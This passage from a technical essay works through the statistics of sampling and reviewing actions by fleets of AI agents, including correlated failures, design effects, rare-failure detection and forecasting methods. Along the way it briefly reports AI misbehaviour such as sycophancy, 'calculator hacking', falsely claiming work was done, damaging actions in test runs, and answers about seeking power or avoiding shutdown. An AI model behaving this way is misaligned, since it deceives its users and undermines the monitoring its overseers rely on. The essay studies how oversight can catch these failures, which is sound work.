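The correlation alone doesn't show how bad the worst hour could be. Suppose an operator gives the same task to all 1,000 copies of the model in the earlier example, which fails 20% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the rest. Then *p* is 10% and ρ is 0.11. About 200 copies fail on a difficult task and none on an easy one. A common-cause model with γ = 1.2% and *q* = 8.9% has the same *p* and ρ, but the whole fleet fails about once every 82 hours. Eckhardt and Lee raised a related doubt in 1985 about whether a single correlation coefficient could describe how failures coincide.

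The common-cause model also oversimplifies in two ways. It gives a correlation of zero for systems that share no parts, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that hard inputs would still make such systems fail together. It also assumes that a shared fault affects every agent, but the GPT-4o update made flattery more likely and did not necessarily affect every conversation.

Nuclear engineers often use a more detailed version, the alpha-factor model, which separately estimates how often a failure event involves one, two, three or more components in a group. They have the data to do this. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, used American nuclear industry records from 1997 to 2015, in which two analysts check the classification of each event. Ghanem and Al-Bander had to assume some of their most important values, including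 a beta factor of 0.9 for an auditor from the same model family as the agent. To estimate γ for its own fleet, an organisation would need to record how many agents each fault affected, including faults that affected only one.

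## What does a sample still show when failures are correlated?

Samples are commonly used to measure how often a fleet failed during a past period, and correlated failures don't make that measurement any less reliable if the reviewer reads single actions. They make it considerably less reliable if the reviewer reads whole sessions instead, and they can make a forecast nearly worthless.

Suppose a fleet of agents took 1,000,000 actions yesterday, in 25,000 sessions of 40 actions each. A session is one agent's run at one task and produces one transcript. Of these actions, 10,000 (1%) were failures, but the reviewer doesn't know that yet.

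### Measuring a period that has ended

The reviewer numbers the actions from 1 to 1,000,000 and has a computer draw 2,000 of the numbers at random. On average, 20 of the 2,000 actions will be failures.

Yesterday's 10,000 failures might have been unrelated slips at scattered times, or a bad update might have made every agent fail for about 15 minutes, with no other failures that day. The chance of drawing exactly 20 failures, or any other number, is the same in both cases. The computer is equally likely to pick any action on the list, so only the number of failures matters, not which agents failed or when.

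Suppose a list of six actions contains two failures. Of the 15 possible pairs of actions, six contain no failure, eight contain one and one contains both. The average share of failures across the pairs is therefore (6 × 0 + 8 × ½ + 1 × 1)/15 = 1/3, the same as the share on the list. This is true even if a single broken agent caused both failures. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) gives the general result, a classical theorem that the mean of a simple random sample is an unbiased estimate of the mean of a fixed list.

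For a sample of *n* actions from a list of *N*, the variance of the estimate is

(1 − *n*/*N*)*S*²/*n*.

*S*² measures how much the actions on the list differ when each failure counts as 1 and each success as 0. On a long list it is very close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of failures. Dividing by *n* makes the variance smaller as the reviewer reads more actions. The factor 1 − *n*/*N* is the share of the list left unread, so the variance falls to zero when the reviewer reads everything. For the six actions, *S*² is 0.267 and the formula gives (1 − 2/6) × 0.267/2 = 0.089, which matches the variance across the 15 pairs. For yesterday's fleet, it gives a standard error of 0.22 percentage points and a margin of error of 0.44 points. The intraclass correlation, ρ, does not appear in the formula.

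Soil scientists have debated for decades whether classical sampling theory applies to soil, where neighbouring patches resemble each other much as copies of one model do. De Gruijter and ter Braak (1990) argued in *Model-Free Estimation from Spatial Samples* that it does, because the theory assumes nothing about how the soil varies and drawing the sample at random makes the measurements independent. They called false the view, held by many soil scientists, that the theory required independent measurements and so could not apply to soil.

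In a simulation for *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference*, Brus drew two random points 1,000 times from one map with obvious spatial structure and found no correlation between the first value and the second. The values did correlate when Brus instead fixed two points 10 metres apart and generated 1,000 different maps. Whether two measurements are independent therefore depends on whether one imagines repeating the random draw or the process that generated the map. Brus also lists several publications that get this wrong, so readers may well encounter the claim that correlated data always make a sample less informative.

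The result depends on a complete list and on a reviewer who recognises a failure on reading it. The Irish audit regulator's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (IAASA, 2022) classes a failure to recognise an error as "non-sampling risk", which a larger sample does not reduce. A shared fault can also make the list incomplete. If a bad update made the agents fail and stopped them from logging their actions, those failures would be missing from the list, and the sample would suggest that the agents were working properly.

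### The cost of reading whole sessions

A reviewer often can't judge an action without knowing what led up to it, so reading 50 transcripts from beginning to end may take much less time than judging one action in each of 2,000 transcripts. Survey organisations make a similar choice when they interview many households in a few villages. Kalton, Brick and Lê explain in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* that listing and interviewing households spread thinly across a whole country is uneconomical.

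The saving has a cost in precision, and the design effect measures it. Let σ² be the variance of a single action's score, again with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and let each session have *m* actions. The variance of a session's total score has two parts:

- Each of the *m* actions contributes σ², for a total of *m*σ².
- Each action also varies together with the *m* − 1 others in its session. The covariance is ρσ² each time, for a total of *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ².

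The sum is *m*σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the session's average score, and dividing again by the number of sessions gives the variance of the average across all of them. If the reviewer reads *n* actions in total, the result is

(σ²/*n*)[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

A simple random sample of *n* actions from a very long list would have a variance of σ²/*n*. The expression in square brackets is therefore the design effect, a term the statistician Leslie Kish coined in 1965. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independently drawn actions that would give the same precision.

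Suppose the reviewer reads 50 of yesterday's sessions, with 40 actions in each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7, so the 2,000 actions give only as much information as 2,000/12.7, or about 157, independent ones. If the reviewer treated all 2,000 as independent, they would report a margin of error of 0.44 points on a failure rate of 1%, when the true margin is 1.55 points. With a margin that wide, the reviewer can barely distinguish a fleet that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 2% of the time.

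The value of 0.3 is only an assumption. Researchers have measured correlations between copies of a model working on the same task, but those measurements don't cover two actions in the same session. The value also depends on what counts as a failure. In household surveys, according to Kalton and colleagues, ρ is near zero for age and sex and often between 0.03 and 0.05 for other characteristics. It can be very high for access to a village clinic, because either everyone in the village has access or nobody does. Similarly, an agent's spelling mistakes might be almost unrelated to one another, while an agent that opens the wrong customer's account at the start of a session may get every later action wrong.

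A reviewer controls how many actions to read in each session, but not ρ. *Designing Household Survey Samples* (2008), a United Nations handbook, recommends using as many groups as feasible and keeping each as small as feasible. The table applies this advice to 2,000 actions with ρ = 0.3 and a failure rate of 1%.

| Sessions | Actions read in each | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin of error (points) |
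|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 2,000 | 0.44 |
| 400 | 5 | 2.2 | 909 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 10 | 3.7 | 541 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 20 | 6.7 | 299 | 1.13 |
| 50 | 40 | 12.7 | 157 | 1.55 |

These figures assume that the reviewer picks actions at random within each session. A reviewer who always read the first five actions would miss any fault that appears only late in a task. The United Nations handbook describes design effects much larger than 2.5 to 3 as undesirable for a survey's main results. To keep the design effect below 3 when ρ = 0.3, a reviewer could judge at most seven actions per session.

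Real sessions also vary in length, which raises the design effect further. To account for this, Kalton and colleagues replace *m* with a weighted average, the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the sum of the group sizes. Suppose 45 of the 50 sessions have 20 actions and the other five have 220. The total is still 2,000 and the ordinary average is still 40, but the weighted average is 130. The design effect rises to about 40, so the 2,000 actions give only about as much information as 50 independent ones. More than half of the actions come from five sessions, so the estimate depends heavily on which long sessions the reviewer drew.

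### Why reading more of one group stops helping

For a single group of *m* cases, the effective sample size is

*m*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] = 1/[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*].

As *m* grows, the term (1 − ρ)/*m* shrinks towards zero and the effective size rises towards a limit of 1/ρ, which is 3.33 when ρ = 0.3. A session of 40 actions is worth 3.15 independent ones, and a session of 400 is worth 3.31. If all 50 sessions had been ten times as long, the reviewer would have had to read 20,000 actions instead of 2,000, and the effective sample size would have risen only from 157 to 166.

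*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) turns the formula round to find how many cases from one group would be worth a desired number, *n*₀, of independent ones. The answer is

*n*₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − *n*₀ρ).

When the correlation between failures is ρ = 0.3, reviewing 21 cases gives as much information as reviewing 3 independent ones. Reviewing 231 gives as much as 3.3 independent cases, and no number of cases gives as much as 3.4.

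The limit can be very low in practice. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated the same item repeatedly. For the model with the most strongly correlated ratings, ten ratings were worth 1.116 independent ones, twenty would be worth 1.123, and no number would be worth more than 1.130. Even for the least correlated model, the limit was 1.99. Judgments from different models can be correlated too. By the same arithmetic, the nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were worth about two independent ones, though they came from seven model families.

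Correlation limits what one group of actions can show about other groups. A reviewer who reads all 40 actions in a session knows that session's failure rate exactly, however strong the correlation. But those 40 actions provide only about as much evidence about the other 24,999 sessions as three independent actions would.

A whole day's actions can also form a group. If everything the fleet did yesterday depended on one model version, one set of instructions and one price feed, even all million actions may be weak evidence about a day when one of these changes.

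### Predicting the next period

In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), the statistician W. Edwards Deming distinguished enumerative studies, which examine a finished batch, from analytic studies, which examine the process that made it. A buyer who tests samples from a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it has an enumerative problem. A farmer choosing which variety of wheat to plant next year has an analytic one. Deming's test was to ask whether examining every item would answer the question. It would for the ore, apart from errors in the testing, but not for the wheat, because next year's weather will be different.

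Estimating yesterday's failure rate is an enumerative problem, while deciding whether to keep the fleet running tomorrow is an analytic one. Another simulation by Brus shows how large the difference can be. Brus generated a map of 100 correlated values from a process with a known average. Reading all 100 values removed all uncertainty about the map's own average, but the estimate of the process's average still had a variance of 0.051. A single value had a variance of 1, so the whole map gave only as much evidence about the process as about 20 independent values (1/0.051). Brus argues that the effective sample size is the right measure when estimating the process's average, but not when estimating the average of a finished map from randomly drawn points.

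*On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) attributes the randomness in such process models to "largely allegorical notions", such as an infinite population from which nature drew the real one. The process is more concrete for AI agents because the same software will run again, its wording is partly random, and its operator will eventually update it.

The hardest events to predict are shared failures that have not happened yet. Suppose that a fleet has run for 30 days without one. Let γ be the chance that a common cause disables the fleet on any given day, and assume that it is the same every day and that the days are independent. The chance of 30 clean days is then

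(1 − γ)³⁰.

This equals 5% when γ is 9.5%. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that γ is at most about 10%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same limit (3/30). If the daily chance were 9.5%, the reviewer would expect nearly three such days in the next month.

The number of actions the reviewer read each day does not affect this calculation. If the reviewer read 1,000 randomly chosen actions a day for 30 days and found no failures, the failure rate for the past month was probably below 0.01%. But as evidence about common causes, those 30,000 actions count as only 30 observations, one for each day.

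Reading more actions does help detect very short events. If every agent failed for one minute, a random sample of 1,000 actions from that day would have about a 50% chance of including at least one failure, and a sample of 4,000 would have a 94% chance. Once the sample is large enough to reveal any event that matters, only more days can lower the limit on γ. The reviewer would need 299 clean days to lower it to 1%, and more than eight years of clean days to lower it to 0.1%.

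Even this calculation may overstate the evidence, because it treats every day as an independent test. If shared failures come mainly from updates, a day without an update adds little. A month with three harmless updates then counts as only three tests, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that the next update causes a failure is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%.

No choice of sample can fill this gap. Deming thought only knowledge of the subject could, and gave the example of a railway that carried iron ore. Two years of tests had shown little relation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of ore per car. The railway could use this result because its engineers and accountants were confident that the next year would be similar, which they could not have learned from statistical theory. Deming was less impressed by an airline's promise of 1,250 hours of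 testing "under all conditions" for some new aircraft, since past tests could not have covered every future condition.

An operator of AI agents has some knowledge of this sort. It knows when it plans to change the model, and it can test the new version on tasks that caused trouble before. It can also learn from other fleets, as nuclear engineers do by pooling records of common-cause failures across the industry. But a forecast based on this knowledge is only as reliable as the judgement that the other cases are comparable.

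### The same average with a much worse day

Correlation changes how bad a day can get, even when the average number of failures stays the same. If a fleet has 10,000 agents and each has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, an average of 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 agents fail per day, whatever the correlation.

If the agents fail independently, the standard deviation of the daily number of failures is √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3. Most days have between 4 and 16 failures, and fewer than one day in 1,000 has more than 21. If the agents either all fail or all work, then on average 999 days out of 1,000 have no failures and one has 10,000. The average is still 10 a day, but the standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 316.

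When ρ is between 0 and 1, the factor 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ applies again, with the whole fleet of *N* agents as the group, so the variance of the number of failures is *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

| ρ | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 |

A correlation of 0.01 would hardly matter to a reviewer who examined brokerage branches of 20 people each. In a fleet of 10,000 agents, it makes the standard deviation ten times as large as it would be if the results were independent, because each agent's result is slightly correlated with those of 9,999 others.

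Even a standard deviation of 316 understates the problem, because each day either no agents fail or all 10,000 do. Suppose the operator's staff can clean up after 50 failed agents a day. They could easily keep up with independent failures, but would need 200 days to clean up after a single failure of the whole fleet.

Even a reviewer who reads every transcript from the all-or-nothing fleet has about a 69% chance (0.999³⁶⁵) of seeing no failures in a year, and so of learning nothing about how it fails. The independent fleet would have about 3,650 failures in the same year. Anyone comparing the two records would probably judge the all-or-nothing fleet to be safer, even though it is more dangerous.

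If a shared failure has already happened, the reviewer can see it in the timing of the failures. Suppose two reviewers each read 1,000 actions from last month and find ten failures. Both estimate a failure rate of 1%, with the same margin of error. But the failures the first reviewer found fell on nine different days, while those the second found all fell within the same hour and almost certainly had a common cause.

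An average hides this pattern because it stays the same when the observations are reordered. Deming warned that statistics such as the mean and variance lose the information in the order of the data, and he recommended simple charts that show results in sequence. A reviewer of agents could likewise chart each failure by time, marking the model version and the tools involved. This takes little extra work, and the estimate of the overall failure rate remains valid.

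### How correlation can help the reviewer

When many failures have the same cause, a reviewer who finds one of them may be able to find the rest. Suppose that yesterday's 10,000 failures all came from Danish invoices, because the agents' shared instructions gave the wrong Danish tax rate. The reviewer's 2,000 randomly chosen actions would include about 20 of these failures. After understanding one of them, the reviewer could find the rest by searching the log for Danish invoices. If the 10,000 failures had been unrelated, the reviewer would still have found about 20, but could not have searched for the others.

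When failures are correlated, investigating the cause of one found in a sample can reveal others. Correlation doesn't make a random sample more likely to include a failure in the first place, as the two versions of yesterday showed.

Under IAASA's standard, an auditor must investigate the nature and cause of every error in a sample. If many errors have a common feature, such as a location, a product line or a period of time, the auditor may extend the checks to every item with that feature. The auditor may treat an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances", after further checks have given a high degree of certainty that it does not affect the rest of the population. Presuming that an error is not a one-off is also a sensible default when reviewing work by copies of one model.

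The American aviation regulator, the FAA, applies the idea to repairs. Under its *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), it issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition in one product that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive can require inspections, restrictions or repairs for all of them. Mechanics still have to repair each aircraft separately, and a brokerage firm whose brokers share a bad habit has to retrain them one at a time, though some may ignore the training. An operator of agents can sometimes fix all of them by correcting one file, much as OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery by changing its instructions.

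A cause is easiest to find when the fault appears every time, but a fault may appear in only some runs. In Khurdi's test, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. A reviewer who replayed that task once would have had about an 84% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and might have dismissed the original failure as bad luck. With 20 replays, that chance would have fallen to about 3%. Replaying a task is easy compared with anything a supervisor could do with a broker, but the operator must have kept enough of the original conditions to reproduce them.

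A sample also can't reveal a fault that hasn't yet caused an error. If the Danish invoices don't arrive until next month, none of yesterday's actions will contain the error, even though every copy already has the faulty instructions. If only one action in 100,000 involves a Danish invoice, a random sample of 2,000 has about a 2% chance of including one.

The correction must reach every copy and work in each one. Some agents in a fleet may have their own instructions or tools, which could block the correction or make it harmful. The FAA's airworthiness directives apply even to modified aircraft, and an owner whose modifications interfere with the required work must ask the agency to approve an alternative. An operator of agents would similarly need to know which agents differ from the standard version.

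Finally, the repair is also an update to the whole fleet, so a mistake in it could become the next common cause of failure. The clean days before the repair are only weak evidence about the repaired version.

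## How many actions must be reviewed to find a rare failure?

A random sample of 2,000 actions can measure a failure rate of 1% fairly well, but it will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million actions. To have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure at least once, a reviewer has to read about 3 million actions. That number depends on how rare the failure is, and it is practically the same whether the agents have taken a hundred million actions or a hundred billion.

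### The chance of seeing at least one

Suppose that a share *p* of all actions are failures and that the reviewer reads *n* actions, drawn at random from a much longer list. Each of them has a probability of 1 − *p* of being harmless, and all *n* are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one action in a million fails, a sample of 2,000 actions has a 0.2% chance of containing a failure. A sample of a million has only a 63% chance, because samples of that size contain one failure on average, but some contain two or three and many contain none.

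A sample of *n* actions has a 95% chance of including at least one failure when (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the reviewer needs about 3/*p* actions. Conversely, a reviewer who finds no failure in *n* actions can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which gave the upper limit of 3/30 on the daily chance of a fleet-wide failure after 30 clean days. It is accurate even for small samples. After 100 clean actions, it gives a limit of 3%, and the exact limit is 2.95%.

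A person who judges 200 actions in an eight-hour day has a little over two minutes for each. At that pace, reviewing 3 million actions takes 15,000 working days, or 60 years at 250 days a year. After the first year, the reviewer would have about a 5% chance of having seen the failure. A fleet taking 10 million actions a day produces ten such failures daily, or about 220,000 over the 60 years. A team of 15,000 reviewers could review 3 million actions in a day, but that is almost a third of the actions the fleet takes in that time.

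A reviewer who recognises only half of the failures will see them at a rate of *p*/2, and needs 6 million actions.

Reviewers may also need to see a failure more than once to recognise it, especially if they don't know what to look for. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set a stricter standard when they searched conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their automated audit would detect a new kind if it appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance that any of them would appear too rarely to be detected. Each kind could therefore have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, which requires an average of about 20 appearances instead of 3. In a sample of about 700,000, 20 appearances correspond to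 a rate of 0.00286%, compared with 0.0004% under the rule of three. By this standard, finding a one-in-a-million failure requires reviewing 20 million actions, which would take 400 working years.

### What volume changes

The number of actions a reviewer must check to estimate a failure rate also depends on how rare failures are, not on how many actions the agents take. The standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of the rate, is about 1/√(*np*), where *np* is the number of failures the reviewer can expect to find. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes 10,000 actions if the rate is 1% and 100 million if it is one in a million.

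More failures go unseen as volume grows. If an operator can accept only a certain number of failures a month, the acceptable failure rate falls as the fleet takes more actions, so reviewers must use the sample to establish a lower rate.

If the list contains *K* failures and the reviewer reads a share *f* of it, the chance of missing all of them is about (1 − *f*)^*K*. A 95% chance of finding at least one therefore requires reading a share of about 3/*K* when *K* is large. With 1,000 failures, reading 0.3% of the list is enough. With ten, the reviewer has to read about 26%, and with only one, 95%. An operator who can't accept even one failure a month therefore gets very little reassurance from a sample unless it covers nearly the whole list.

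This is a reason to review a fixed percentage of actions, rather than a fixed number, in some cases. The table compares a reviewer who reads 1,000 actions a day with a team that reads 1% of each day's actions. It shows how many failures of one kind must occur in a day for each to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

| Actions per day | Failures needed if 1,000 actions are read | Failures needed if 1% are read | People needed to read 1% |
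|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300 | 300 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 30,000 | 300 | 500 |

If a reviewer checks a fixed number of actions, the lowest failure rate they can detect stays the same as the fleet grows, but that rate represents more failures. This method suits an operator who wants to know whether the fleet is getting better or worse. An operator who wants to hear of a problem before it has happened more than a few hundred times needs to have a fixed percentage of actions reviewed. The number of failures that can occur before the reviewer detects the problem then stays the same, but the number of actions to review grows with the fleet.

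Neither approach finds a one-in-a-million failure quickly. In the largest fleet in the table, 500 people reading 1% of actions would need 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing it. Five people reading 1,000 actions a day between them would need more than eight years.

These calculations treat the failure rate as constant, which it would not be after a bad update.

### How much do agents produce?

The best public figures are for agents that write software. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their daily work. The average session contained 101 tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file. The median was 25, and the longest 1% of sessions had about 1,400 or more each. Those sessions contained at least 14% of all the calls, so a reviewer who reads only typical sessions misses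 a good deal of what the agents do. SyFI TraceLab's *How much work does one coding session, and one request, contain?* reports an average of 92 calls and a median of 23 for a larger collection.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. In each turn, the agent took about ten actions on average and wrote about 2,400 words. This suggests roughly 40 actions and nearly 10,000 words per session, which would take about 40 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The figures exclude agents that ran without a person in the conversation, whose sessions might well be longer.

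The developers in TraceLab had longer sessions. Their agents produced an average of about 44,000 tokens per session (a token is a word or part of one), which is perhaps 33,000 words and more than two hours' reading. Some of that was reasoning that the companies encrypt, so a reviewer could not have read all of it.

A reviewer might get through actions faster by reading whole sessions, so transcript lengths also provide a check on the 60-year estimate. Three million actions make up about 75,000 of Anthropic's typical sessions, which would take 25 working years to read at 40 minutes each. They make up about 30,000 of TraceLab's average sessions, which would take over 30 years. Both estimates cover only what the agents wrote, not the files and results they were responding to. If failures tend to cluster in the same sessions, the reviewer would need to read even more.

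A large company's agents could plausibly take ten million actions a day. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reported that OpenAI's monitoring system had analysed tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents in five months. Even 20 million runs would be about 130,000 a day. That would mean 13 million actions a day if each run were as long as an average TraceLab session, or 1.4 million if each were only the response to a single request, which took about 11 tool calls in TraceLab. Williams and colleagues write that a typical run can involve hundreds of calls, which makes the higher figure more likely.

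The volume of agent work is also growing quickly. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of Codex users at the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, using several agents in parallel. The median output of the company's research staff was 56 times what it had been in November 2025.

OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) gives a wider view, because the company passes requests on to many developers' models. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, about 46 times as many. The share from agents rose from 19% to 79%.

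Token counts greatly overstate how much there is to read, because an agent processes its earlier work again at every step. In TraceLab, about 96% of the models' input tokens were this repeated history. But if actions grew anywhere near as fast as tokens, a team that read 1% of them would have had to hire dozens of new reviewers for every one it had a year earlier.

### Running a new model on old conversations

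A developer can look for rare failures before release by giving a new model many real conversations to continue. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested this with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. The conversations came from people who got free access to older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting the collectors publish what they wrote.

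Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI drew about 100,000 of these conversations at random. They removed the last reply from each and had five newer models write a replacement. An AI judge checked every reply for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. By the rule of three, a sample of this size has a 95% chance of containing a failure that occurs in 0.003% of replies.

OpenAI could also check the estimates against real use, which outside researchers usually can't. For each model, Sheahan and Carroll compared the WildChat rates with rates from roughly 200,000 or more ChatGPT conversations. Ninety-five percent of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000, but not to tell whether a new model fails twice as often as the old one.

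The method depends on old conversations resembling current ones, an assumption that is weakest for agents. In about two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations, the user sent at most two messages. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Even these comparisons used ChatGPT, where agents do far less of the work than in Codex.

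Williams and colleagues used the same method on OpenAI's own recent conversations. Their estimates were typically within a factor of 1.75 of the real rates, compared with 2.44 for WildChat. Overall, the estimates were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. But the method gave the closer estimate for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

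The largest prediction error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their large errors, including this one, to differences between the test environment and the real one.

An agent is much harder to test this way, because its next step depends on files and services that may have changed. An unreleased agent could also do damage if it acted on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the response to each tool call, in a test based on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past responses and read-only network access. They then had another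 model try to tell the simulated runs from the real ones. It mistook the simulation for the real run 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have the extra materials, the figure was 11.6%.

When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks in this simulator, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real runs. This is encouraging evidence that the method can work for agents, though repeating a model's own tasks is an easier test than forecasting a new model's behaviour.

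Running a model on old conversations lets a developer find failures earlier, and an AI judge makes it easy to check a large sample. But neither reduces the number of cases needed to find a rare failure. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the chance is about 10%.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

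A harmless reply can still contain information about risk, because the same query might have produced a harmful reply on another try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to forecast risk across far more queries than the researchers tested.

For each query, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model would behave in a particular bad way. They could sometimes calculate this directly from the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and otherwise had to repeat the query many times. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries.

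Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it will shrink by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have an exponent of 2.67, which is a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 would have a chance of about 1 in 60. A developer who saw no harmful replies in 1,000 test queries would therefore have good reason to worry about a release that would receive 100,000.

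Jones and colleagues estimated this trend from the ten riskiest queries in each test set. Their main experiments covered requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low.

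Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones. A fit to ten queries depends heavily on which ten the test happens to include. The method also assumes that future queries will be like those in the test, but users who learn what works will probably change what they ask.

The study included misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, only as answers to multiple-choice questions, and did not test agents carrying out tasks. A model's choice on such a question may differ from what it would do halfway through a long task. To apply the method to an agent, an operator would have to restore and rerun the same situation many times.

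### Making a rare failure common

Repeating a query can reveal failures that one reply would almost never show. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

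Ten thousand tries per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events. They made a less safe version of the model by altering its internal activity as it ran, then drew replies from this version and corrected for the difference. The estimate of the original model's failure rate is

(1/*k*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the harmful replies,

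where *k* is the number of replies drawn, and *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe version would write exactly the reply *x*.

Suppose the original model responds harmfully once in 10,000 tries, the unsafe version does so once in ten, and the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write each harmful reply. Of 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/1,000 of a failure, so the total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's correct rate of 1 in 10,000. If the researchers had drawn 500 replies from the original model instead, they would have had only about a 5% chance of seeing any failure.

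In the experiments, this method matched the results of plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires a reliable judge and access to the model's weights, which a company that rents a model from a developer usually doesn't have. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

A good estimate for one request may also be a poor guide to the risk from a slightly different one. Rewording a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply from less than one in a million to 19%. Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst risk in a set of new requests from their estimates for many others, but the requests were paraphrases of the same 309 originals, which makes this a favourable test.

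Importance sampling is harder on long tasks because the correction for a whole run is the product of the corrections for its steps, so small differences compound. If the original model were 10% more likely than the unsafe version to take each of 100 steps, the run would get a weight of almost 14,000, and a few such runs could dominate the estimate.

Another method mixes the two models in different proportions. The mixture chooses each word using a weighted combination of the models' scores, and the tester measures how often it fails at proportions where failures are common enough to measure. Suppose the mixture fails 10% of the time when the original model has a weight of 60%, 1% of the time at 70% and 0.1% at 80%. If the trend holds up to a weight of 100%, the original model fails about 1 time in 100,000. The tester can estimate this rate without seeing the original model fail.

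In a test with harmful requests to Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, mixing needed up to 30 times fewer runs than plain repetition. The test measured how well each method separated requests that the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never answered. Separating the two groups is easier than accurately estimating how often the model answers each request. The straight trend is also only an observed pattern and may not hold for other models or for agents.

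Importance sampling and mixing both work best if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. Suppose an agent very rarely exposes a password by writing it to a public log, while its unsafe version usually exposes it by email. The tester would see many leaks by email and few in logs, and could easily conclude that the original agent was safer than it is.

A 30-fold reduction would cut the review from 3 million actions to 100,000, or from 60 working years to two. But these methods reduce the number of runs needed in a test, where the tester chooses the situation and knows what kind of failure to look for. A reviewer can't use them to search a log of the fleet's past actions for an unknown problem.

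## Can sampled review act in time when agents work at machine speed?

A sample can pick up a sudden fault in a large fleet within a fraction of a second, but this is of little use if nobody reads the sample until the next day. The time to detection is the wait until the sample includes a bad action plus the review delay, which is the time until someone who can stop the agents learns of that action. The wait depends on how much the reviewer samples. When agents work fast, nearly all the damage happens during the review delay.

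### The wait and the review delay

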